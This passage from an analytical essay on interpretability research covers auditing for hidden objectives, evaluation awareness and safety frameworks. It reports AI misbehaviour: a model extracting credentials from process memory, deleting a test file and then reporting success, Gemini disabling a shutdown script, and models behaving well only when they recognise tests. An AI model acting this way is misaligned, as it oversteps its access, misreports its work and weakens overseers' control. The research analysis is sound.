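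In a later, subtler test of an NLA, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, under a system prompt containing a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the NLA text did. As with the rabbit couplet, the team edited that text, changing "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. This produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector did. Because the edit concerned the reward and named no number, the result is decent evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the answer. However, the model's behaviour changed with small details of the prompt and did not seem to reproduce through Anthropic's public interface.

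A more troubling result came from a session in which a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit a signed change. The model lacked the credentials to sign it and eventually tried to extract them from the memory of a running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at intervals during the attempt. Anthropic's researchers found that strongly amplifying this feature suppressed the credential hunting, rather than increasing it as one would expect, often because the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused. Turning the feature down also suppressed the hunting, but in that case the model tried ordinary means and never considered searching memory.

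The team saw the same reversal with other features for forbidden actions. In some settings, moderate amplification made the bad action more common, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. None of these outputs were the gibberish that models produce when researchers steer them too strongly.

Anthropic's explanation is that such a feature represents both the action and its wrongness, so a small amount brings the action to mind while a large amount triggers something like guilt. In support, the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative, such as disgust and rage, though the similarity was only about 0.13 on a scale where 1 means identical directions. The explanation is plausible, but the team arrived at it after seeing the results, and it fits a rise, a fall, or a rise followed by a fall.

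Steering therefore tests both the label and a theory of what the model does with the concept. A researcher who expected strengthening the feature to increase the behaviour would have rejected a label that may well be right. A developer who wanted to use the feature as a safeguard would have a bigger problem, because steering can increase or decrease the behaviour depending on its strength and the setting.

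Other steering results were just as hard to predict. Vectors for feeling peaceful or relaxed made Mythos Preview more likely to take destructive actions, apparently by reducing how much it deliberated, while vectors for frustration and paranoia made it more careful. The effects of individual features often changed during post-training, so a result from one version may not hold for the next. Some interventions elsewhere in the literature multiply a feature's value by as much as 15, which may put a model in a state it never reaches on its own.

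### Checking readings of evaluation awareness

Nobody can observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked whether their readings of Opus 4.6 at least moved in the right direction when they changed something that should raise or lower that belief.

Researchers sampled 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and produced an NLA description for each token. A language model graded the descriptions, and the researchers counted a transcript as aware if at least one of its 50 descriptions referred to a test. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%. This agreement supports the grader's reading of the descriptions, but the descriptions themselves could still be false.

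| What the researchers changed | Expected effect on the readings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations compared with real use | Higher in evaluations | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, against 4% for internal coding sessions |
| Steering towards or against evaluation awareness | Up or down to match | Moved as expected on all six evaluations |
| Rewriting prompts to be more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within noise |

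The 4% came from two of 50 coding sessions, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations. On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never voiced suspicion. By Anthropic's count, the readings suggested awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a public coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, but in less than 1% of ordinary chats.

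The three manipulations aren't equally convincing. The researchers built the steering vectors from prompts that announced a test, so when the NLA wrote about tests, it may only have been describing the direction they had added. The comparison with real use is also inconclusive, because a model can recognise the format of a famous benchmark without drawing any conclusion about its own situation. Rewriting the prompts is the cleanest manipulation because it doesn't edit the activations directly, but it gave the weakest results. Together, the three make it likely that the readings track something related to evaluation awareness, which is roughly what the researchers conclude.

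The researchers describe the measure as relative, suitable for comparing evaluations or conditions, and say they have no evidence that it is calibrated. So a reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. In a test where the model could blackmail an engineer, the measure showed less awareness than the model expressed openly. The model's stated suspicion took up only a small part of a long response, so a sample of 50 random tokens could easily miss it, and even the descriptions of the tokens next to it showed no sign of it.

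The rule that one token in 50 is enough is also arbitrary, and a rough calculation shows how much depends on it. If every token had the same independent chance p of a positive description, the share of transcripts counted as aware would be

1 − (1 − p)⁵⁰

A result of 26% corresponds to p of about 0.6%. For the same behaviour, sampling 5 tokens would have given 3%, and sampling 500 would have given 95%. Real tokens aren't independent, so the actual differences would not match these figures, but the percentages clearly depend on the sampling as well as the model. Similar caution applies to the 29% that Anthropic had reported for Mythos Preview a month earlier.

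*Why did my model do that?*, a set of investigations into odd model behaviour, concludes that when ground truth is missing, the closest substitute is agreement between several methods with unrelated errors. Those investigations used only methods that don't look inside the model, and their most effective check was changing the prompt or the environment.

When two tools disagree, auditors have to decide which one to trust. Mythos Preview once deleted a test file during training and then reported success without mentioning the deletion. NLA descriptions referred to a grader on about 10% of the tokens, but no SAE feature for grader awareness appeared. Anthropic was inclined to trust the NLA because the theme recurred so often, and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature. That may be right, but if auditors treat agreement as confirmation and blame the SAE for any disagreement,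 the comparison can never count against the NLA.

### The planted objective

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by training a known property into a model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams that knew nothing about the goal to investigate. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders (SAEs), attacks on the model's behaviour, and analysis of its training data.

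The goal was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5. Its makers first trained it on synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study, which listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share. According to the study, reward models give higher scores to recipes that include chocolate and lower scores to answers that advise seeing a doctor. The makers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and hide why it did so.

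An earlier study found that an auditing agent succeeded on this model with an SAE trained on the planted documents and failed with one trained without them. A developer auditing a real model can't count on having the relevant documents to train on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their SAE and their NLA on generic text, though the NLA started as a copy of the audited model and so inherited some knowledge of the documents.

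The auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the model and use different combinations of tools. To succeed, it had to find the root cause of the model's strange habits, not just list them. The cause was that the model had learned that these habits exploited documented flaws in reward models.

| Training data the auditor could search | With the NLA | With the SAE |
|---|---|---|
| None | Won 12–15% of the time, against under 3% without the NLA | No reliable improvement |
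| All of it | Won more often than without the NLA | No reliable improvement |
| Only the first-stage documents | No benefit, since search alone did well | No reliable improvement |

In a typical case where the NLA did better than the SAE, the auditor asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate in it, and ran the NLA on the response. The NLA's descriptions identified the behaviour as an instance of known reward-model biases. The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, so it could reveal the habit but not link it to the cause. The NLA helped only with that link and didn't significantly increase the number of habits the auditor found.

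The comparison is evidence for NLAs, but a 12–15% success rate is far too low for a dependable audit. If runs were independent, ten of them would include at least one correct report roughly 72–80% of the time. On a real model, someone would then have to pick the correct report out of the ten without knowing the right answer.

The researchers also had help that a real auditor would lack. They trained the NLA just before the model's midpoint, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs placed two thirds of the way through, the depth used in the team's main evaluations of Claude, identified individual biases but never their connection to reward models. The team also extended an earlier rubric to credit evidence from the model's internals, after finding that it undervalued reports that used such evidence, and calibrated it on 22 hand-graded reports. That seems fair, although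 it favours the kind of evidence an NLA provides. Anthropic calls the game a toy model of misalignment and interprets the result cautiously.

### From planted flaws to natural ones

The way researchers plant a flaw may make it easier to find than a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) studied seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters, fine-tuned on narrow subjects. The fine-tuning had shifted the activations even on the first few tokens of a text, and the shift revealed what the training was about. Mixing unrelated data into the training weakened these traces. Results also depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe, according to work cited in *How to train your model organism* (2026). *AuditBench* (2026) partly addresses this by comparing tools across many behaviours planted in several ways, but it still tests only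 planted behaviours.

The most direct test of transfer so far uses behaviour that researchers did not plant. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran models on real user prompts and had an AI investigator look for surprising responses. In one response, Gemma-3-27B misread a short function that generates random numbers, giving its range as 2 to 9 when it was 2 to 11. The investigator suspected that the parameter names "max" and "min" caused the error. With those names, 26 of 30 responses contained the error. After the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", 1 of 30 did.

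Thousands of experiments like this provided the ground truth. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, read a transcript and judged whether an edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. An edit counted as a real cause if it changed the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as a false lead if the change was at most 15. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues chose these tools because each had helped in audits of planted flaws.

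None of the tools improved on reading the transcript alone. This held for two target models and predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 tried overnight to find better prompts and settings. The tools did influence the answers, and the NLA helped in the random-number case. In other cases, it missed the relevant information or misled the predictor about as often as it helped. The descriptions usually included both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but the transcript normally showed both already. Only 0.6% of the real causes were explicitly described as causing the behaviour.

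This result is serious evidence against the hope that success on planted flaws will carry over, but it isn't conclusive. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes, while system cards tend to cover stranger ones, such as writing code to fool a grader, which may have clearer internal representations. The task also requires predicting what would happen if the prompt changed, whereas an auditor often wants to know what the model represented at the time. The researchers still find it discouraging that the tools failed where the causes were simple and checkable.

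Bazzani and Mossing found a similar split in a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. They showed it questions with the correct option marked, then marked a wrong option instead. A judge used NLA descriptions to decide whether the mark had caused the model's mistake, and neither longer training nor a better NLA design improved the results. Their NLAs were better at revealing things the model had picked up but could not readily report. Qwen usually identified the period of a book excerpt, or a writer's native language, more accurately from NLA descriptions than from the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so NLAs have less to add as models improve.

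Activation oracles have done even worse on checks of this kind. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* attributes many of their apparent successes to paraphrasing nearby text. On three tasks where paraphrasing couldn't help, the oracles scored at or near chance.

### How much weight a finding can carry

Missing ground truth doesn't explain whether companies use interpretability, because it didn't keep these methods out of audits. Anthropic continued to use NLAs after Mythos Preview, and Bazzani and Mossing report that the NLA descriptions for Claude Opus 4.8 revealed apparent reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the output mentioned.

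The lack of ground truth better explains what companies can do with an interpretability result. Readings have had the most influence where they led to evidence that people could check independently. The NLA readings of the Russian replies led to a diagnosis because researchers could open the training data and find the mistranslated examples, after which nobody had to trust the NLA. People could also read the transcripts that SAE features flagged during Mythos Preview's training and see the model searching for grading criteria. With the deleted test file, however, no record could confirm what the model had represented about its grader, and Anthropic did not test whether that representation affected the model's actions.

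Karvonen and colleagues discuss a system card reporting that a model viewed its bypass of a permission as legitimate. This is reassuring only if the model would have held back had it thought the bypass was illegitimate, and a reading of its activations is weak evidence for that. They recommend treating such causal claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them. They also note that most case studies in system cards never compare interpretability tools with a plain reading of the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tools added.

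Missing ground truth explains less about live safeguards. Smith and colleagues gave SAE detectors and probes the same labelled prompts, so ground truth was available, but the SAE detectors still performed worse.

Missing ground truth also can't fully explain why behavioural tests decide releases, because those tests lack it too. A model that behaves well in a test may behave differently in use, and developers can't know beforehand whether it will. But a behavioural test gives them an observed result that another team can repeat, even if the teams disagree about what it predicts. With an interpretability claim, such as that the model suspected it was being tested, people must first be persuaded that the model's internals were read correctly before they can debate what the claim implies. This makes interpretability evidence harder to use in a release decision, but the difference is one of degree,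 and companies already make these decisions on uncertain evidence.

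## What academic work rewards and which models academics can open

Some weaknesses in the evidence so far come from researchers' habits rather than technical limits. Many researchers who publish a new way to find concepts in a model don't train a linear probe for comparison, though they could. Orgad and colleagues attribute this to what the field rewards. If they are right, interpretability researchers could publish thousands of papers and still offer companies little they would want to use.

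### New methods and "merely engineering"

An argument published in May 2026 begins with peer review. Reviewers can accept an interpretability paper because its method is new, without asking what anyone could do with the result. Researchers who use an existing method to solve a real problem may hear that their work is "merely engineering". An academic who needs publications therefore has good reason to invent another method.

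In other areas of machine learning, shared benchmarks limit this habit. Researchers who propose a new image classifier have to show that it beats earlier ones on a widely recognised test, and over time the field moved from handwritten digits to photographs. Interpretability researchers have no such agreed test. They often compare a new method only with other interpretability methods, which Orgad and colleagues call "grading on a curve". A method can look like progress for years before anyone learns whether prompting or fine-tuning would have been enough.

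The gap between research and use then sustains itself. Many studies examine a small model predicting a single token because that is easy to control, but real users get answers many tokens long. Engineers outside the field see no decisive evidence that interpretability methods beat simpler ones, and to use them, they would have to learn specialised software and a good deal about the model's internals. So they don't use the methods, and researchers get little feedback from deployment.

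This is plausible, but Orgad and colleagues mostly argue for it without measuring it. They don't give acceptance rates for applied papers and method papers, the obvious comparison. Conferences do sometimes reward careful testing. ICML, a leading machine learning conference, published a study by Kantamneni and colleagues that found sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did not improve on ordinary probes.

Some support comes from people with very different goals. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues for continuing to pursue full explanations and ties progress to ever stricter metrics. A result that meets a stricter standard may look no more impressive than older ones, so nobody wants to write it up. The post proposes that the field value rigour much more than it does.

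The nearest thing to a measurement comes from an ICML 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability. Orgad and colleagues report that 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who criticised them as not actionable enough. That share is high for researchers who had chosen a workshop about practical use. But one critical reviewer was enough for a paper to be counted. Assuming three independent reviewers per paper, each would need to criticise only 8% of papers to produce the same figure.

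The figure also doesn't show that the other 78.2% were useful. A reviewer may not have raised the issue, and a paper that satisfies its reviewers may still change nothing outside the workshop. The percentage doesn't identify the cause of the problem, and without a comparable figure for another workshop or an earlier year, it can't show whether the problem is getting worse.

### What outsiders can open

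Most academics cannot apply interpretability methods to the models that companies sell. A customer of a closed model sends text and gets text back. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that no closed model is known to provide its internal states. Without them, an outsider can't train a probe on the model, steer it or run an SAE. Orgad and colleagues point out that worries about powerful closed models are often the reason for doing interpretability research.

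Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, solve part of this problem. They let researchers see the activations, but to study the effects of training, researchers often also need the training data, gradients or saved intermediate versions of the model. Anthropic had to search the model's fine-tuning data to diagnose the unexpected Russian replies. An academic who got the same clue from an open-weight model might not have had access to that data.

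Size is another barrier. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes experiments on very large open models as prohibitively expensive for most academic labs. The memory requirement alone is easy to estimate, since each parameter takes two bytes at the usual 16-bit precision:

| Parameters | Memory for the parameters | 80-gigabyte processors needed |
|---|---|---|
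| 8 billion | 16 GB | 1 |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 2 |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 11 |
| 530 billion | 1,060 GB | 14 |

These are minimums, because activations and gradients need memory too. Beyond about 70 billion parameters, the researcher also has to split the model across several machines and adapt the experiment to the split model.

Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, built a system that lets researchers experiment on large models without running them on their own machines. A researcher writes ordinary code that reads or changes an activation. The NNsight software records the code as a graph of operations and sends the graph to a shared server, where a large model is already loaded. The server runs the model with the extra operations inserted and returns only the values the researcher asked to keep. Many people can share one copy of the model. The service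 runs open models, but a company could, in principle, use the same design to let outsiders experiment on a model's activations without handing over its parameters.

Working on a small model with free tools is far easier. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) examines Anthropic's claims about SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet by studying Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, because the researchers could not open Claude. They used 32 ready-made SAEs, one per layer, each with about 32,000 features. This let them read and steer any of roughly a million features without training anything, and they reproduced Anthropic's basic results qualitatively. The study is useful scrutiny of the method, but any weaknesses it finds in Llama's features may not exist in Claude's.

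### The models that published studies use

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues also measured how far academic research lagged behind the available models. They started with the 411 works cited in a 2024 interpretability survey and kept 184 papers that ran experiments on open-weight transformers. For each paper, they recorded the largest model studied and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing gets about 25%.

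Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6% used no model that scored above 40%, although much better open models were available. The median open model released in 2019–2020 was 2.7 times as large as the median model in the papers, and by 2024 it was 10.3 times as large. Lack of access to closed models therefore can't fully explain why researchers used weaker models, because they also passed over large models they could download freely.

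The researchers had a service to promote, and their sample comes from one survey's reference list. They also had to estimate some older models' MMLU scores from model size. These limitations seem unlikely to explain such a large gap, but the data end in 2024. Since then, Google DeepMind has released SAEs for models of up to 27 billion parameters, and Anthropic has released a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, so ready-made tools now exist for much larger models.

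Old models can dominate research on a topic for years. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviewed research on how language models represent syntax and found that 30% of the results concerned BERT, which Google released in 2018, and 58% concerned BERT or its variants. BERT was available early, performed well and suited many questions, and later researchers presumably also wanted to compare their results with earlier ones. These reasons have little to do with which models companies now deploy.

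*CircuitKIT* (2026) shows a similar pattern in software. Its toolkit has thirteen algorithms for finding circuits, the sets of components inside a model that carry out a particular task. Its developers have tested six of them across four model families, and the other seven only on GPT-2, a 2019 model, with one task that involves working out which person a sentence refers to. Analysing a model with the toolkit also takes less effort than using the analysis, because the search for circuits can run on more than 200 architectures with no extra work, but someone must first describe an architecture's parts before a circuit can be used to shrink a model or limit what training changes.

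### Whether small-model findings carry over

Relying on small models would matter little if findings from them also held for large ones. A 2025 position paper, *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models*, argues that they usually do. According to the paper, models of different sizes tend to develop similar internal representations, and capabilities grow smoothly with size, so a change that steers a concept in a model with 1 billion parameters should also work in one with 70 billion. The paper proposes that companies release small versions of their closed models for outsiders to study.

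*Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) is less hopeful, because a larger model has many more combinations of components to examine, and one output may depend on many of them at once. The proposal for analog models predicts that superposition, the sharing of neurons between concepts, will ease as models grow, while *Not All Attention Is Equal* reports the hypothesis that it gets worse.

The design of a model's attention mechanism may be a better guide than its size to how hard the model is to interpret. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) looked for three kinds of circuit in six models and found that attention design predicted the circuits' structure better than parameter count did. Attention heads move information between tokens. In grouped-query attention, several heads share some of their computations so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Circuits in models with this design were concentrated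 in one or two heads and broke cleanly when the researchers disabled those heads. In models of similar size whose heads share nothing, the circuits were spread out and harder to disable. Six models are too few to settle the matter, but the result is a reason not to assume that every large model is harder to interpret than every small one.

The most direct evidence of transfer comes from Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*. They ran unlabelled prompts through pairs of models and fitted a map M from one model's activations x to the other's activations y, so that y ≈ Mx. If adding a vector v to x makes the first model refuse a request, the map says what to add in the second:

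M(x + v) = Mx + Mv

so Mv should have the same effect there. The team tried this with a refusal direction, a probe for sentiment and a direction for correct answers, on 110 pairs of models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. The tools did transfer, but how well depended on the prompts used to fit the map. A map fitted on the wrong kind of text can fail on another kind, which would explain why earlier researchers reported failures across subject areas.

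This is encouraging for academics who want their findings to last. It helps less with access, because fitting the map requires activations from both models, so an outsider still can't transfer a direction from Llama to Claude. Anthropic could, but it could also build a probe directly from its own labelled examples with almost no effort.

Findings about methods may also transfer from small models to future systems better than findings about the small models themselves. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the post in which Google DeepMind's team announced its change of direction, suggests that most facts learned about a model far from future systems are not directly useful, and that the work is mainly valuable for showing which methods can be trusted. The team holds studies of GPT-2-sized models to a higher standard because researchers can too easily end up investigating a quirk that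 exists nowhere else.

### What Bau, Potts and Nanda want from the field

Low production use is a failure only if production use was the goal. David Bau, who runs an interpretability lab and helped build NNsight, argues that it should not be the only goal. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025), presented at a workshop that December, responded to the Google DeepMind post and described three purposes for the research. The first is to detect when a model's output differs from what it represents internally, which is the purpose closest to a safeguard or an audit. The second, which Bau considers the most important, is to help people learn from AI systems and keep understanding the world. The third, which he had come to defend, is to find out what thinking is, now that humans are no longer the only example of it.

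Bau draws an analogy to Venetian glassmaking. By 1600 glassmakers were selling immensely useful spectacles. In 1609 Galileo pointed a telescope at the sky for no practical reason and saw the moons of Jupiter. A reader objected that Galileo was already deep in the argument about whether the Earth moves, and Bau agreed and revised the post. The history also supports applied work, since the telescope came from spectacle-making.

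Interpretability probes came from academic curiosity. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in the 2010s popularised them by asking whether a network's activations revealed things like sentence length or parts of speech. No company needed the answer. Companies adopted probes only after they had something to screen for, and variants now screen requests to Gemini and Claude.

In August 2025, Christopher Potts of Stanford University responded to critics who say interpretability never improves models. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025), written for a meeting organised by Anthropic and Goodfire, describes cases where it did. In 2013, researchers used a new way of visualising an image classifier to build a better one. The discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a pattern it has seen earlier in a text, later led to better designs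 for a rival type of network. These are good examples, but Potts weakens the claim by also counting informal analysis and intuition as interpretability. Almost any improvement to a neural network involves somebody studying it, so under that definition the critics could hardly ever be right.

Potts concedes much more on safety, where he said he had no success story to point to. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and as far as the public knows, nobody used its activations to find the cause or the fix. Potts said that if his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term and invest in interpretability for when those tests began to fail. He also advised the field to diversify away from AI safety. The diagnosis of the Russian replies came a few months later and comes close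 to a safety success story, but it is only one case and concerns a much less serious problem.

Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team, drew nearly the opposite lesson from the same disappointment. He wants more researchers to work directly on making artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe, and to test their progress on what the team calls proxy tasks. These are tasks that can be measured today and track the real goal, such as finding a hidden objective that other researchers trained into a model. The team's rule is to try prompting, probes and simple steering before anything more complicated. Researchers may follow their curiosity, but after about two weeks they should look for a task that tests whether they have found anything.

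Nanda's favourite example is the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's alignment tests had unexpectedly found no misaligned behaviour, because the model was recognising the tests. When the auditors subtracted a steering vector built from a single pair of prompts, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda stressed how crude this method was compared with the years of work on fuller explanations, which had not helped.

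Critics replied beneath the post that important discoveries rarely begin with a plan for their use. Newton, for example, could not have predicted what mechanics would change. The team accepts that some researchers should work without such a plan, though its members disagree about how many. It argues that too many already do, because they enjoy it. Orgad and colleagues likewise say they accept exploratory work but object to a field that doesn't track whether the work leads anywhere.

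The dispute is partly about proportions and partly about purpose. If researchers worked out exactly how a model retrieves a fact, Bau would count that as a success. Potts would value the theory but also hope it led to a better model. Nanda would ask what the result lets people do about a dangerous system, preferably within ten years. Orgad and colleagues would accept either a safer model or a better one as evidence of use, as long as someone acted on the finding. Only some of these researchers have to see the gap between research and production as a problem.

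### Researchers who already have the weights

The incentive argument explains well why there are so many papers and why so many of them describe new methods on small models. It explains much less about companies, whose researchers can examine the internals of the models they sell and don't depend on conference acceptances as academics do. If academic rewards and closed models were the main obstacles, we would expect company teams to have avoided the same habits and used interpretability widely.

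*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Google DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), trying to lower reconstruction error at a given number of active features. The team now thinks it learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs were useful, because nobody knew how much a lower error mattered. It learned much more once it tested them on tasks. No reviewer had forced the team to use that metric. The team blames a strong bias, which it admits to sharing, towards intellectually satisfying techniques. If that bias is part of the cause, changing what conferences accept would only partly fix the problem.

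Anthropic's early SAE research drew a related complaint. In 2024, Casper's *EIS XIII* checked a new Anthropic paper against ten predictions he had made about it. The three about demonstrations and examples came true, but the paper didn't show that SAEs could compete with other methods on a practical task. Casper noted that Anthropic promoted such work heavily without submitting it to peer review, and wondered whether publicity explained the agenda better than safety did. Commenters defended the paper because it showed that SAEs could work on a large model, which independent researchers couldn't have tested. Anthropic later used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which makes the suspicion about publicity less convincing, but the complaint about missing comparisons was fair.

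Company researchers also skip interpretability when something easier works. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving a series of maths problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. The team had access to the model's internals, but the more elaborate methods took substantial resources to apply, so it read the model's written reasoning instead. That reasoning suggested that Gemini was confused about whether to finish the problems or let itself be shut down. When the team stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and the investigation ended without any demand to examine the internals. Neither restricted access nor rewards for novelty explain that lack of demand.

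The Sonnet 4.5 auditors turned to interpretability because ordinary tests had stopped working and more realistic ones were hard to build. Even then, a simple vector was enough, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did no better despite all the research on them.

As the access argument predicts, the known production uses of Claude's and Gemini's internals came from the developers' own staff, since outsiders could not have done that work on a closed model. But closed weights can't explain why the same staff kept sparse autoencoders out of live safeguards, or why no finding about a model's internals is known to have determined whether it was released.

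Publication rewards, free tools and interesting questions drive the supply of research, while demand depends on whether a company has a problem that cheaper methods can't solve. Comparisons with baselines connect the two. Negative results from other groups helped persuade Google DeepMind's team to cut back its SAE research. Outside researchers thus influenced a company's choice of methods, using the kind of careful comparison that Orgad and colleagues find too rare. When academics don't run those tests, a company has to pay for them itself or guess which methods are worth trying.

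## What a release decision needs and what interpretability supplies

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each publish a framework that describes when a model becomes too dangerous to release without extra protection. None of their thresholds refers to a model's internals, and any written rule that let a finding about internals stop a release would be in these frameworks. This is the clearest support for the idea that interpretability rarely affects releases because its results fit no release criterion. But companies also act on evidence that their thresholds leave out, so the lack of a rule doesn't prove that explanation.

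### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) work roughly the same way. The company names a level of capability that could lead to severe harm, tests whether a model has reached it, and calls for stronger safeguards if it has.

| Framework | What the thresholds cover | Where the model's own tendencies matter |
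|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI in high-stakes settings with some capacity for sabotage, automated research | In the argument that the model will not carry out sabotage |
| Google, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, faster or automated AI research, stealth and situational awareness | In the assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards |
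| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | In "research categories" such as deliberate underperformance on tests |

Most of these thresholds describe things that people can watch a model do, without needing to know how it works. OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, for example, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI says it would halt development of such a model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress.

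Two thresholds are closer to what interpretability research examines. Google's threshold is reached when a model can discover relevant details of its situation and get around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out it seriously undermining human control. Anthropic's threshold for misaligned systems covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for subterfuge. Both thresholds concern what a model could do if it pursued a harmful goal, not whether it has one.

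That second question comes up only after a model has crossed the threshold. Google may then accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have the tendencies that serious harm would require. Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument against sabotage, which could include evidence that the model has no tendency to deceive or manipulate users. OpenAI would handle deliberate underperformance, known as sandbagging, by improving its tests or by assuming the model is more capable than they showed. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses its regulatory obligations, also covers loss of control.

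Examining a model's internals could support any of these judgements. In its plans for models that can automate research, Anthropic promises alignment assessments that meaningfully incorporate interpretability methods. It doesn't specify what those methods must show, so an auditor can't look up which finding would count as a failure.

The companies have good reason to start with capability, because a model that can't help build a weapon is safe in that respect whatever its tendencies are, and testers can look for the ability directly by trying hard to bring it out. Google's framework accepts a model that reaches none of its thresholds, on the grounds that it should lack the abilities needed for severe harm.

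Behavioural tests seldom supply a true go/no-go criterion either. Anthropic stopped relying on prespecified evaluations in October 2024 because its best tests changed too often. Its current policy calls for a strong argument and states that the company can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment is adequate. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the policy's fundamental design principle. Much of the other evidence has no pass mark, so an interpretability result without one is at less of a disadvantage than it first appears.

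### The difficulty of showing absence

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know whether a dangerous tendency is absent from everything the model will do in use. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature or a natural language autoencoder (NLA) description is evidence that something is present at one point in one transcript. Finding no such feature or description is much weaker evidence that the tendency is absent, because the auditor may have read the wrong transcript or the autoencoder may have missed the concept.

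Behavioural tests have the same difficulty, but testers can at least estimate how much a clean result is worth. If a behaviour occurs independently in a share p of transcripts, the chance of seeing it at least once in n transcripts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, testers need about 3/p transcripts, where p is the fraction of transcripts in which it occurs. For a behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 transcripts, that is about 300,000. Testers can reduce that number by designing situations that provoke the behaviour, but they then have to guess how the provoked rate relates to the rate in ordinary use.

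Interpretability could, in principle, detect a dangerous tendency from far fewer transcripts than behavioural testing needs. If a model represented a plan to deceive in one transcript out of 1,000 but acted on it in only one out of 100,000 (invented rates), a perfect detector of the plan would need about 3,000 transcripts, while a test for the behaviour would need about 300,000. Internal evidence could therefore reveal the tendency before anyone has seen the behaviour, which is probably the best reason to want it for a release decision.

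But real detectors make mistakes. With a false alarm rate of 1%, those 3,000 transcripts would produce about 30 false alarms and three true alarms, and someone would have to tell them apart. Missed cases are worse, because nothing draws attention to them.

### What one test can do to a decision

The following example uses invented figures. Before running an interpretability test, a company thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model is seriously misaligned. The test catches 60% of seriously misaligned models and raises a false alarm on 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the probability of misalignment after a clean result:

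(0.05 × 0.4) / (0.05 × 0.4 + 0.95 × 0.9) ≈ 2.3%

After an alarm, it is

(0.05 × 0.6) / (0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 24%

The test can change the decision only if the company's limit on acceptable risk lies between 2.3% and 24%. A company that accepts no more than 1% would hold the model back after either result, and one that accepts 30% would release it after either. If the limit is between 2.3% and 5%, the company would hold the model back without the test but release it after a clean result. If the limit is between 5% and 24%, it would release the model without the test but hold it back after an alarm.

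Most people would presumably want the limit for a catastrophic risk to be well under 2.3%. The test would have to catch about 98% of seriously misaligned models to bring the probability down to 0.1%, with the other figures unchanged. Anthropic usually describes the risks it accepts as "low" or "very low", so an outsider can't work out whether a test of a given quality could affect its decision.

The result also depends heavily on the share of misaligned models that the test catches:

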